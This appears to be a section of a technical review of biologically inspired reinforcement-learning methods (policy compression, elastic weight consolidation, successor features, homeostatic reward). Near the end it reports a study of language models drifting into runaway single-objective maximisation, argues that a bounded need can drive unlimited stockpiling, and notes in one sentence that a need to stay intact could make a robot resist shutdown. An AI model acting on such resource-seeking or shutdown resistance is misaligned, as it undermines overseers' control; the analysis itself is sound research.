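In policy compression, the default habit is the same in every situation. Real habits are more specific, such as turning left at a familiar corner. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, allow the default to depend on the situation but charge for its complexity. Their method, minimum description length control, maximises:

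E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

R is the reward, π₀ is the default policy and π is the policy that chooses actions. L(π₀) is the number of bits needed to describe the default, and L(π | π₀) is the number needed to describe how the agent departs from it. The principle comes from statistics, where the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of the model and the data together.

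Both policies are recurrent networks that receive the same observations. To keep the default policy simple, the algorithm adds noise to that network's connections and favours settings that tolerate more noise, since noisy connections carry less information. The other network can override the default, but the algorithm penalises each departure. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that habit and deliberation divide the work this way, with habit handling frequent behaviour using little information and deliberation taking over when the reward justifies using more.

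They trained an agent to go to whichever of two goals a cue indicated. The cue indicated one goal more often than the other. The complete agent followed the cue to both goals. When they removed the overriding network, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the more common one. People with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex often make a similar mistake, heading for familiar places instead of the one they were told to find.

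The longer the agent had trained on an action, the more slowly it gave up that action once it no longer affected the reward, as also happens in overtrained animals. This is because a long-practised habit pulls the overriding policy towards it. Moskovitz and colleagues compare patterns of behaviour, not exact quantities, and some of the patterns depend on how heavily they weight the terms. Still, because one model reproduces so many findings, it is useful evidence that habit and deliberation might serve a common purpose.

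The method also helped the agent learn new tasks. After training on some goals in a grid, the agent found the shortest path to new goals in fewer trials than an agent with the same architecture but no complexity penalty. It adapted faster on a simulated running task too. These tests measured how fast the agent learned a related task, not how well it performed before any new learning.

### A smaller fall from a lower height

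Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how the penalty per bit affects an agent when hazards keep moving. Their agent uses SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that learns from the action it actually takes next, and is penalized for departing from its default habit. It crossed a series of either 20 icy lakes with holes or 20 cliff edges with monsters. The hazards were in different places each time, and the agent had 100 episodes to learn each lake or cliff edge. Wu and Sims tried 51 penalties from 0 to 5 and repeated each series 50 times.

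With a higher penalty for using information, the agent's performance dropped less after each switch, but it also earned less by the end of each block. The smaller drop is hard to interpret alone. An agent whose return falls from 50 to 45 loses less than one whose return falls from 100 to 60, but most owners would prefer the second agent because its return is still higher. A compressed agent has a clear advantage only if its return after the change is higher than that of an uncompressed agent.

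It is also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from penalizing agents for using information. In *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), a robot learned through a narrow internal code with a random component and an information penalty. Replacing it with an equally narrow code without the randomness or the penalty made almost no difference on a pen task and slightly slowed learning on a tool-hanging task. These experiments measured learning, not robustness, but they give a reason to compare agents trained with an information penalty to agents that only have a narrow internal code.

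### A warning light that rarely comes on

A robot becomes more robust by ignoring the colour of the tiles, but it becomes dangerous if it also ignores hazard warnings. Suppose the household robot has a light that comes on when the floor ahead is wet, which happens on one trip in a hundred. The robot's reward is 1 for carrying the plates onward over a dry floor, −10 for doing so over a wet one, and 0 for stopping. A robot that ignores the light averages 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 per trip, while one that stops whenever the light is on averages 0.99.

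Obeying the light uses only 0.081 bits per trip on average, because the light is nearly always off. With a penalty of 1 per bit, obeying gains 0.10 and loses 0.08 to the penalty, and the best policy stops at about 95% of warnings. With a penalty of 2.5 per bit, obeying loses 0.20, which is more than it gains. Stopping at only some warnings also loses more than it gains, so the best policy ignores the light.

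During training, the designer would see only a slightly lower return. If the robot then moved to a home where the floor is wet on one trip in five, it would average −1.2 per trip by ignoring the light, compared with 0.8 by obeying it. The compression that protected the robot from new tiles would therefore have made it less robust to a change in how often floors are wet.

Rarity alone doesn't make the robot ignore a warning. Each time the light comes on, stopping uses about 6.6 bits, and it would use only one more if warnings were half as common. If the reward for crossing a wet floor were −100 instead of −10, the robot would stop even with a penalty of 2.5 per bit. The danger is greatest when the reward understates the harm or when training contains too few wet floors, though an ordinary agent would struggle with those problems too.

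There is some evidence that compressed agents use more information where it matters. On a simulated running robot, RPC used more bits for observations that were more valuable for future reward. In Wu and Sims's simulations, choices near holes and along the cliff edge still depended on the agent's exact position when a stronger penalty on information made behaviour elsewhere more uniform. But those hazards stayed in place throughout a block, so the agent encountered them often. A rare warning is harder for RPC in particular to use, because its model won't have predicted the warning and the penalty will apply to nearly all of the information in it.

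The result also depends on what the compression is meant to preserve. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) distinguishes a code that identifies the agent's surroundings from one that keeps what the agent needs for control. If a code is judged only by how much it reveals about the surroundings, recording the wet-floor light adds at most 0.081 bits, however serious an accident would be, and recording the colour of the tiles could add more.

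An agent can also fail to consider the right action. In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) add a limit on how many actions a person considers. They cite evidence that people tend to think of actions that are generally good, even when those actions are harmful in the current situation. Stopping is worth nothing on 99 of the robot's 100 trips, so a robot that selected options this way might not consider stopping.

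A designer can exempt important warnings from the penalty on using information, for example by connecting the wet-floor sensor directly to the brakes, but this works only for hazards the designer has thought of.

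## Do memory and predictive maps help when the task changes?

A robot penalized for using information may never learn to use a rare warning. A robot can also lose a skill it already has as it keeps learning. Suppose the household robot learned to carry plates in a house with stairs, then spends a year in a flat without any. If it keeps training the same neural network all year, it may fall on the next staircase. Engineers have looked to animal memory for ways to prevent this. They have also borrowed a kind of predictive map, which helps when the robot's owners want something different.

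### Why networks forget

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, the adjustable strengths of its connections. Training on a new task changes whichever weights reduce the error on that task, including weights that an earlier task depended on. The damage doesn't show up during training because the new data contain no examples of the old task. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. It doesn't happen if training mixes examples from all the tasks, because the network can then learn weights that suit all of them.

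In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain gets such a mixture from two memory systems. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences, while the cortex changes slowly and learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus replays its memories to the cortex, so the cortex alternates between learning from old and new experiences.

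Experience replay in DQN is a simple version of this process. The agent trains on samples from a buffer of recent steps. Consecutive steps tend to look alike, so mixing them with older ones makes training more stable. Sandbrink and Summerfield note that people often liken this to the interaction between hippocampus and cortex.

But the buffer leaves out much of the theory. It only supplies training data, whereas an animal can act on a hippocampal memory directly. The buffer also discards its oldest entries to make room for new ones, so one that holds 500,000 steps contains nothing about stairs once the robot has taken 500,000 steps in the flat. Subramanian and colleagues add that this kind of replay uses only experience of the agent's current task, so it doesn't help with new tasks.

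### Protecting the important weights

An agent could retain old skills by storing all its past experiences, but the memory it needs would grow with the number of tasks. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes another method, inspired by experiments on mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow and stay enlarged for months, even if the mouse learns other things. When experimenters erased only the enlarged parts, the mouse lost the skill.

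Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes some of a network's weights similarly hard to change. After task A, it estimates how much each weight matters. While learning task B, it minimises:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information and measures how sensitive performance on task A is to that weight. λ sets how much task A counts. Each weight's term acts like a spring that pulls the weight back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

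Suppose two weights both equal 1 after task A, and task B has an error of ½(θ − 3)² for each, which alone would move both to 3. With λ = 1, a weight with F = 10 settles at 13/11, or about 1.18, and a weight with F = 0.1 settles at about 2.82. The network learns task B mainly through the weight that task A hardly uses. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect this to work in large networks because many settings of the weights perform equally well.

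They also tried springs of equal stiffness on a network that had to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently in each task. With equal springs, the network retained much of the first task but had too little freedom to learn the second, while with EWC it learned both. Making only some connections rigid, a detail taken from biology, therefore made a measurable difference, though the formula for choosing them comes from statistics. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the comparison on similar image tasks and again found much less forgetting with EWC, along with slightly slower learning of new tasks.

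In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent switched between ten Atari games, returning to them several times. Each game's score was capped at 1, for human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the agent never learned to play more than one game, and its total stayed below 1. With EWC, it learned several, but it didn't match ten separate networks. The agent also had a replay buffer for each game, a few game-specific parameters and a module that inferred which game it was playing. EWC's penalty protected a game only after 20 million frames of practice.

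One reason for the shortfall may be that EWC underestimates how much some weights matter. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise only where their formula predicted it would have no effect, the agent's score still fell.

EWC helps when old conditions return, whichever part of the interaction changed in between. It would help the robot remember stairs after its year in the flat, but wouldn't help a robot that had never encountered them.

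### Losing the ability to learn

EWC deliberately makes a network harder to change, but training can also do this unintentionally. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses, and repeated this with thousands of pairs, one after another. On early pairs, the networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th pair, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers. The tasks weren't getting harder, so the networks had lost some of their ability to learn. This problem is different from forgetting because it affects new tasks rather than old ones.

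The same thing happened to a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk with PPO. Dohare and colleagues changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing every episode. Most of the units in its network had become dormant.

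Their remedy, continual backpropagation, gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step. Combined with a slight penalty on large weights, it kept the ant learning. Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a random component, but their own results are less clear-cut, because on the image tasks a penalty on large weights let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 pairs without added randomness.

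### Remembering and relearning in 2026

An agent whose task changes many times has to avoid both problems. In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) tested this on a series of small grid worlds where the agent had to navigate, pick up objects and unlock doors. Each task returned later in the series. Their method, TeLAPA, keeps an archive of about 256 different policies for each task. When a task begins, the agent briefly tries a few of these policies and continues training from the most promising one.

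| Method | Mean success rate | Change in success on earlier tasks | Steps to reach the target level on a returning task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, continued from task to task | 0.588 | −0.262 | 6.55 million |
| EWC | 0.487 | −0.014 | 5.58 million |
| One stored policy per task | 0.525 | −0.054 | 5.49 million |
| TeLAPA | 0.706 | −0.303 | 3.35 million |

EWC forgot almost nothing, yet its mean success rate was lower than ordinary training's. A low figure for forgetting can be misleading because an agent can't forget a task it never learned. TeLAPA forgot at least as much as ordinary training but relearned fastest. The relearning times have margins of error of more than 2 million steps either way, so their exact order is uncertain. TeLAPA took about 30% longer to run than ordinary training and used 53 gigabytes of memory.

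The archive helped partly because the best policy for an old task often isn't the best starting point for a new one. In 35.5% of the task pairs Lillo and Cheney examined, another competent policy from the old task did better on the new one.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, stay closer to the theory of complementary learning systems. Their agent, FAME, has a fast learner that trains on the current task and a second network, the meta learner, that afterwards learns to reproduce the actions from every task so far. The meta learner needs only a small stored sample of each task's data. When a new task arrives, FAME compares three starting points (the meta learner, the fast learner's last policy and an untrained network) and continues from the best, which guards against misleading old knowledge.

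After training on sequences of ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the better version of FAME succeeded 77% of the time across all ten. PackNet, which sets aside part of a network for each task, succeeded 49% of the time. An agent that started over on each task succeeded 9% of the time, about what one would expect if it could do only the last task.

However, FAME learned the arm tasks no faster than the agent that started afresh. That agent's success rate must have been about 80% just after training, since it fell by 71 percentage points between the end of each task and the end of the sequence. Saving a copy of each of its ten policies would therefore have worked about as well as FAME, as long as something selected the right copy for each task. FAME itself must be told when one task ends and the next begins, and the owners of a household robot are unlikely to do that. Its fast learner is also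 slow compared with a hippocampus, since it trained for a million steps on each arm task.

Forgetting may be less severe in large models with broad earlier training. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares such models with a small network on a series of robot manipulation tasks, but these models learned from recorded examples instead of rewards. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls learning without forgetting one of the field's major unresolved challenges.

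### A map of where a policy leads

All these methods preserve skills. An agent can also store where its behaviour leads separately from how much reward it finds there. Peter Dayan proposed this in 1993 under the name successor representation. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines it as a table M, in which M(s, s′) is the discounted number of future visits to state s′ that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows its policy. The value of a state is then:

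V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′)

R(s′) is the reward in state s′, and the sum is over all states. Suppose the robot's policy takes it from the hallway to the kitchen and then to the sink, where the task ends. With γ = 0.9, the hallway's row in the table contains 1 for the hallway, 0.9 for the kitchen and 0.81 for the sink. If the reward is 10 at the sink and 0 everywhere else, the hallway's value is 8.1. If the owners then buy a dishwasher and the reward at the sink falls to 2, the hallway's value drops to 1.62 as soon as the robot learns the new reward. A Q-learning robot would need several more trips before its values reflected the change.

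The agent learns the table from prediction errors, as in temporal-difference learning, but about visits instead of rewards:

M(s, s′) ← M(s, s′) + η[1(s = s′) + γM(s_next, s′) − M(s, s′)]

The term 1(s = s′) equals 1 when the two states are the same and 0 otherwise, and s_next is the state after s. This takes less computation than planning because the agent doesn't simulate a route. But if someone pushes a sofa across the hallway, the hallway's row still predicts 0.9 visits to the kitchen. Much like a Q-learner, the robot has to run into the sofa repeatedly before that number falls.

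Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, looked for the same strength and weakness in people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* sets out the steps of the task. Participants first learned two sequences of three pictures, each of which ended in a different reward. They then saw the sequences again from the second picture onwards, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped. Finally, they chose between the two first pictures, which they hadn't seen since the change. The three kinds of learner should respond differently:

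| Learner | After the rewards swap | After the third pictures swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Keeps its old preference | Keeps its old preference |
| Successor representation | Changes its preference | Keeps its old preference |
| Model-based | Changes its preference | Changes its preference |

In two studies, people adjusted better to swapped rewards than to swapped pictures. Momennejad and colleagues conclude that a successor representation, a kind of predictive map, could underlie these only partly flexible choices. People still adjusted somewhat to swapped pictures, so they may well combine such a map with some planning.

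In rodents, the evidence for a predictive map comes from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Their activity also depends on rewards and on the animal's usual route, as expected of a predictive map. This suggests that the brain has such a map, but it doesn't show that rodents cope better with new rewards than with new routes.

### Reusing old policies for new rewards

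The table describes only one policy. If the robot has always gone to the kitchen, its map contains little about what it would find by going to the laundry room. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* lists changes in policy and transitions among the things that behaviour based on this map handles poorly.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by storing several policies, and they count features of what happens instead of visits to states. They write the reward at each step as φ · w, where φ lists the features and w says how much each is worth. For each stored policy, the agent learns ψ, the discounted total of each feature it can expect. An action's value is then:

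Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Suppose the features are dishes delivered and loads of laundry delivered. From the robot's current position, the kitchen policy has ψ = (4, 0) and the laundry policy has ψ = (1, 3). While the owners care only about dishes, the weights are w = (1, 0), and the policies score 4 and 1. If the weights change to (0.2, 1), the scores become 0.8 and 3.2, and the robot switches to the laundry policy without relearning either one.

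The agent makes this comparison in every state and takes the action with the highest score under any stored policy. The result can beat all of them if the kitchen policy is better in some rooms and the laundry policy in others. If the stored values are exact, it can't do worse than the best of them. Barreto and colleagues also limit how far the result can fall short of the best possible policy:

shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · φ_max · (distance from the new w to the nearest old one)

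Here φ_max is the largest size of the features at any step. If the robot learned its laundry policy for weights of (0, 1), the new weights are 0.2 away. With γ = 0.9 and φ_max = 1, the shortfall is at most 4. A bound of 4 isn't very reassuring for a robot earning 3.2, but the guarantee improves as the old and new tasks become more alike.

In one experiment, an agent crossed four rooms and collected three kinds of object, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps over 250 tasks. Successor features more than doubled the average return of a method that reuses old policies, which got about twice the return of Q-learning. In another, a simulated arm trained to reach 4 of 12 target positions also got better at reaching the other 8, but its designers had chosen features that measured its distance from all 12. If an agent's owners start to care about something its features omit, such as scratches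 on the table, the agent has no feature to weight for it.

The method also assumes fixed dynamics. If a sofa blocks the kitchen and the kitchen policy now delivers nothing, the policy's stored features remain (4, 0) until the robot relearns them. With weights of (1, 0), the robot keeps choosing the kitchen policy over the laundry policy, which would still deliver one dish.

### Repeating what worked before

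Episodic control comes closest to using the hippocampus as a store that guides action directly. The agent stores the situations it has met and the returns that followed. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored ones and averages their values, giving closer matches more weight. For example, if a robot enters a new kitchen and matches it to one worth 5, with a weight of 0.8, and one worth 1, with a weight of 0.2, it values the new kitchen at 4.2 straight away. Subramanian and colleagues describe how reusing values this way reduces the time an agent needs to learn about new states.

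Charles Blundell and colleagues built an influential version in 2016 that stores the highest return it has obtained from each action in each situation. On Atari games it learned quickly at first, because it could repeat a successful sequence of actions after finding it once. With enough training, slower methods such as DQN overtook it on many games.

Remembering only the best return works well when actions have predictable effects but is dangerous when they don't. Carrying the tall stack of plates brings either 3 or −10, so it is worth −0.9 on average if the robot drops the stack 30% of the time. An agent that remembers only its best return still values it at 3, and would continue to do so however often it dropped the stack after the floor was waxed. Episodic control can help an agent get started in unfamiliar states that resemble old ones, but this version is badly suited to a change in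 dynamics.

### The cost of recovering

Even the ants that kept their ability to learn walked worse each time the friction changed, and recovered only as they adapted. Dohare and colleagues were measuring whether the ants could keep recovering, and by that standard continual backpropagation succeeded. A robot's owner would also want to know how far performance falls and what the robot breaks before it recovers. At one step per second, TeLAPA's 3.35 million steps would take about 39 days.

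A stored skill can avoid the drop altogether if an old task returns and the agent recognises it. Successor features can avoid it on a new task, but only if someone tells the agent the new weights. Otherwise the agent has to work them out from the rewards it receives. A robot that delivers only dishes will learn that they are now worth 0.2 each, but not that laundry is now worth 1. With estimated weights of (0.2, 0), the kitchen policy scores 0.8 and the laundry policy 0.2, so the robot keeps delivering dishes unless it explores.

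## Do several competing needs make an agent steadier?

A robot that receives a fixed reward for each dish it delivers gets as much for the hundredth as for the first. An animal that has eaten enough stops eating and looks for water or somewhere to sleep. This is part of homeostasis, the regulation of internal conditions such as temperature and blood sugar. Robots have comparable needs, and *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* lists energy, intact sensors, and motors at a suitable temperature. An agent with several needs it can satisfy might switch between them instead of pursuing one thing without limit.

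### Reward as relief

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, build needs into the reward itself. Each internal level h has a set point h*, its ideal value. The drive D measures how far all the levels are from their set points, and the reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces it:

D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

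r = D before − D after

With a single need, a set point of 10 and squared distance (n = 2, m = 1), eating 3 units at level 6 lowers the drive from 16 to 1, for a reward of 15. Eating 3 more takes the level past the set point to 12 and raises the drive from 1 to 4, for a reward of −3. At level 6, no amount of food gives a reward above 16.

The return over the agent's whole life has a limit too. Adding up the discounted rewards gives:

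G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

D₀ is the drive at the start, and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. Since drives can't be negative, the return can't exceed D₀. The agent also can't increase its return by starving itself before a meal, because the hunger lowers the return by at least as much as the meal raises it. To maximise its return, it has to keep its levels close to their set points, which is Keramati and Gutkin's central result. The proof requires a discount factor below 1. Without discounting, only the first and last drives affect the return, so a robot could let its battery run almost flat every day without lowering its return, as long as it finished with a full one.

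*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) cites work by Yoshida and colleagues in which a simple reward just for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour.

The exponents determine how needs compete. With n = 4 and m = 2, a meal that closes a food gap of 2 units gives a reward of 4 if the agent has no other need. If the agent is also 4 units short of water, the same meal gives a reward of only about 0.5. Keramati and Gutkin count this as a strength of the model, because hunger inhibits sexual behaviour in animals and a lack of calcium reduces their appetite for phosphorus.

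They also argue that such an agent learns to avoid extreme states without having to visit them. They simulated 100,000 agents for 1,500 steps each. The agents started 30 units from the set point and could move one unit up or down at each step. None got more than 61 units from the set point. An agent that wanders outwards soon steps back by chance, and by then it has learned that moving outwards is punished. But 61 units is about twice the starting distance, which could be fatal if the danger begins at 50. The agents could also always step back, whereas a robot whose battery dies in the garden can't return to its charger.

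### One learner per need

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) asked whether a single learner should handle all of an agent's needs. They placed an agent on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful around a different point. The agent could see the nine squares around it and its own internal level of each resource. Each level had a set point of 5, started at 0.5 and fell slightly at every step, so an agent that stayed beside one resource would run short of the others. Each run lasted 30,000 steps with no restarts.

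The baseline was a DQN whose reward was the reduction in the combined drive, with n = 4 and m = 2. The modular agent had four smaller DQNs, one per need, which together had as many parameters as the baseline. Each network received the same observations but a reward only for its own need. The agent added the four networks' values for each action and usually took the action with the highest sum. MaxPain similarly uses separate learners for reward and pain. Dulberg and colleagues chose the discount factor that worked best for the baseline and used it for both agents, so the tuning didn't favour the modular one.

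Halfway through the experiment, one of the levels was fixed at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single learner's were badly disturbed and didn't clearly recover. The modular agent had also stabilised its levels sooner and needed almost no random exploration.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each network benefits from exploration driven by the others. When the need for water decides where the agent goes, the food network gets experience of places it wouldn't have led the agent to. Each network may also need to learn about fewer features of the world, so a change in the others should disturb it less. Their follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compared the two designs in a variety of simulated environments. Modular agents were robust when the environment changed,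 and they still maintained homeostasis well as the number of needs increased. Further analysis again suggested that exploration and more efficient representation were the reasons.

The drive formula suggests another explanation for the 2022 result. A level stuck at 20 is 15 units from its set point. If the remaining needs are satisfied, raising one level from 3 to 5 normally gives the single learner a reward of 4, but with the stuck level in the formula the reward is about 0.04. The modular agent's networks calculate their drives separately, so the relevant network still receives 4. The single learner may have failed because its reward had almost vanished rather than because it was a single network. A fairer baseline, which the 2022 paper doesn't include, would be one network that receives the sum of the four separate rewards. The inhibition between needs that makes the model realistic for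 animals could be a disadvantage in a robot with a broken gauge.

Splitting the agent into separate networks also causes problems. Each network uses Q-learning, so it values the next state as though it alone will choose the next action, and its estimates tend to be too high. Adding the networks' values also gives more influence to whichever network produces the largest numbers. Dulberg and colleagues propose that an additional learner could adjust the weight of each need as circumstances change.

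### Sensing damage from the inside

These agents could read their internal levels exactly. A real robot can measure its battery level but probably not the wear on a bearing. Animals sense their body's internal state through interoception, and the brain appears to combine these signals with predictions about the body.

Engineers detect faults in a similar way. As Mahajan and Seymour explain, a model predicts the sensor readings that should follow a motor command, and a large gap between the predicted and actual readings, called a residual, indicates a fault. Suppose the household robot's model predicts that the shoulder motor will draw 2 amps, give or take 0.2, to lift a plate. A reading of 3.5 amps might mean a worn bearing or just a heavy casserole dish. A force sensor in the wrist could distinguish the two, since its reading would rise with a heavy dish but not with a worn bearing.

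Mahajan's thesis applied this idea to robots that repeat the same movements. The robot learns what sensor readings to expect during each movement and uses deviations from them to detect a fault, locate it and react. In one demonstration, the robot learned two ways of picking up an object and putting it down. The approach depends on repetition, so a household robot that handles different objects in different rooms would find it harder to tell a fault from an unfamiliar task.

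A sensor reading may also leave the robot uncertain about its condition. Mahajan models injury as a hidden state that an animal has to infer. On this account, an animal that prods a wound accepts some pain now for information that helps it avoid worse harm later, much as the robot tested its gripper on a plastic cup. He also uses the model to explain how pain can become chronic when an animal doesn't get information about its recovery.

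The need to protect an injury competes with other needs. Mahajan and Seymour cite experiments by Goldstein and colleagues in which hunger or thirst suppressed sustained pain. That makes sense for an animal that will starve if it rests, but a robot with a loose arm shouldn't ignore the fault because its battery is low. Its designer may prefer a fixed limit for some needs, even though animals seem to manage without one. Mahajan and Seymour add that very few methods handle both outside dangers and internal damage.

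### Do agents keep their balance?

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) proposed benchmarks for testing whether agents can balance several objectives and share resources with other agents. Some objectives have a set point, while others have no upper limit but each additional unit is worth less than the one before. For example, if the value of each good is the square root of its amount, 16 units of one good and none of another are worth 4, while 8 units of each are worth about 5.7. An agent that understands the objective should therefore collect both.

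Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, adapted the benchmarks for language models and simplified what the models have to observe. There are four tasks:

- use a resource sustainably
- keep one level near its target
- keep several levels near their targets
- balance objectives that have no upper limit but diminishing returns

In the tasks with targets, the simulation occasionally pushes a level away from its target, and the model has to correct for this.

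*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, starts from an old worry about reinforcement-learning agents that maximise one quantity without limit, such as an imagined machine that turns everything into paperclips. The language models in the study sometimes did something similar. They handled the tasks well at first, but in some runs they later switched to maximising a single objective, even when they were supposed to keep several levels near a target. They still had plenty of room in their context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, so the switch wasn't simply due to running out of space. One possible cause is self-imitation, in which a model repeats a pattern from its own earlier answers.

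These failures show that a model can respond correctly to a target for a while and then stop doing so. They don't show how an agent trained on drive reduction would behave, because the models were following objectives given in text. Comparing the same model with and without homeostatic training would be useful. Even a thermostat can hold one level near a target indefinitely, so the tasks with several objectives are more informative. The latest revision of *BioBlue* dates from February 2026, before the strongest current models appeared, and how often those models would fail is unknown.

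*Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a design that could help identify why models drift in the *BioBlue* tasks. Five language models operate a heater and a fan to follow a changing target temperature for about 360 minutes, in one-minute steps. Some prompts also include an instruction to use the heater or the fan as little as possible. A model can get a prediction of its plan's effects, and a checking step sends back invalid plans. If the same aids stopped the drift in the *BioBlue* tasks, poor foresight would be a likely cause, but if the drift continued, self-imitation would become more plausible.

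### Can a bounded need produce unbounded behaviour?

A robot with a full battery has no use for more charge, but a spare battery could still be valuable because the power may fail tomorrow. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day of a power cut that would take the robot's charge from its set point of 10 down to 0, for a drive of 100. The expected drive is then 1 per day. A spare battery that cuts the chance to 0.1% lowers this by 0.9, a second that cuts it to 0.01% lowers it by another 0.09, and a third might lower it by 0.009. The reductions shrink but never reach zero. If storing each battery adds 0.05 per day to the drive, the robot stops at two. If storage adds nothing, the robot has a reason to go on collecting batteries forever, even though its set point stays at 10.

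Keramati and Gutkin designed their theory to explain this kind of foresight. In one experiment they discuss, animals received a warning cue each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to correct the deviation before it happened. An agent that can do this can also stockpile. Squaring the distance strengthens the motive to stockpile, because a shortage of 10 then counts a hundred times as much as a shortage of 1, so it is worthwhile to prepare for rare disasters.

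A bounded need also does little to restrain an agent that has another source of reward. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T for very tasty food, whatever the animal's level:

r = D before − D after + T

With T = 5, the second meal in the earlier example earns 2 instead of −3, so the agent eats it. In the simulations, the agent's level settled above the set point. A fixed reward for every dish the robot delivers is the same kind of bonus, so the robot will look after its battery sensibly but still deliver dishes without limit. To prevent that, the designer would have to give the task a set point too, such as an empty table. A need to stay intact could also give the robot a reason to resist being switched off.

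The agent's estimate of its needs can also be wrong. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals judge food by its taste and smell before digesting it, which would explain why they seek out saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. The proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable holds only if such estimates are right on average. If a robot's reward comes from its battery gauge and the gauge is stuck at full, recharging will earn it no extra reward.

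Finally, someone has to choose the needs, their set points and how much each one counts. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution settled these for animals. A robot's designer can accidentally change how much a need counts by choosing different units. If the designer measures battery level from 0 to 10, a gap of 4 from the set point produces a squared drive of 16. On a percentage scale, the same gap is 40 and the drive is 1,600, so the robot will neglect almost everything else to recharge.

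## Do the gains carry over to conditions that were not tested?

An agent with a separate learner for each need kept its internal levels balanced when one of them got stuck. The test took place on a small grid, so a robot's owner can't tell from it what to expect in a bigger house, with a greasy lens or with a real battery. The same doubt applies to the other mechanisms borrowed from animals. The table gives one main result for each mechanism.

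| Mechanism | What changed | Strongest baseline | Gain | Tested further? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear that follows surprise (Mahajan and colleagues) | The goal moved to another corner | The same agent with constant fear | Found the new goal efficiently, while the baseline kept its old behaviour | Three other small grids, with new settings for each |
| Fear as a forecast (SAGE) | Other cars drove more dangerously | FNI-RL, which also has a fear signal | 79.6% success against 63.8% | A new route, with an expert's help, and a real wheeled robot |
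| Weighing the worst outcomes (Chow and colleagues) | Obstacles moved by one square | A policy that minimised the average penalty | 5 failures in 400 runs against more than 120 | No |
| Estimating control (Sandbrink and colleagues) | How often choices took effect | The same kind of network, trained on reward alone | Adapted, while the baseline didn't | A second task, in which the agent could restore its control |
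| Arbitration between habit and planning (Meta-Dyna) | Goals changed often | Standard algorithms | Higher average reward | Three tasks, including a version of Pong |
| Using less information (RPC) | A heavier body or a slippery floor | An uncompressed policy | Coped better with large changes | Missing and altered observations, all in simulation |
| Protecting important weights (EWC) | Ten Atari games took turns | The same agent without EWC | Learned several games instead of one at most | Small grid worlds, where it succeeded less often than ordinary training |
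| Storing where policies lead (successor features) | Familiar objects had new rewards | A method that reuses old policies | More than twice the return | A simulated arm with new targets |
| One learner per need (Dulberg and colleagues) | One internal level stuck at 20 | A single learner of the same size | Kept the other three levels steady | More needs and other simulated environments |

In six of the nine rows, the baseline is much the same agent with the mechanism removed or held constant. This comparison can show that a mechanism helps, but not that it helps more than other ways of making an agent robust. Most of the experiments also tested the kind of change the mechanism is built to handle. Successor features were tested with new rewards but not with a blocked route. EWC is the clearest case of a gain that didn't carry over. Of these experiments, only SAGE's used a physical robot, though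 MaxPain, which keeps separate values for reward and pain, has also steered one.

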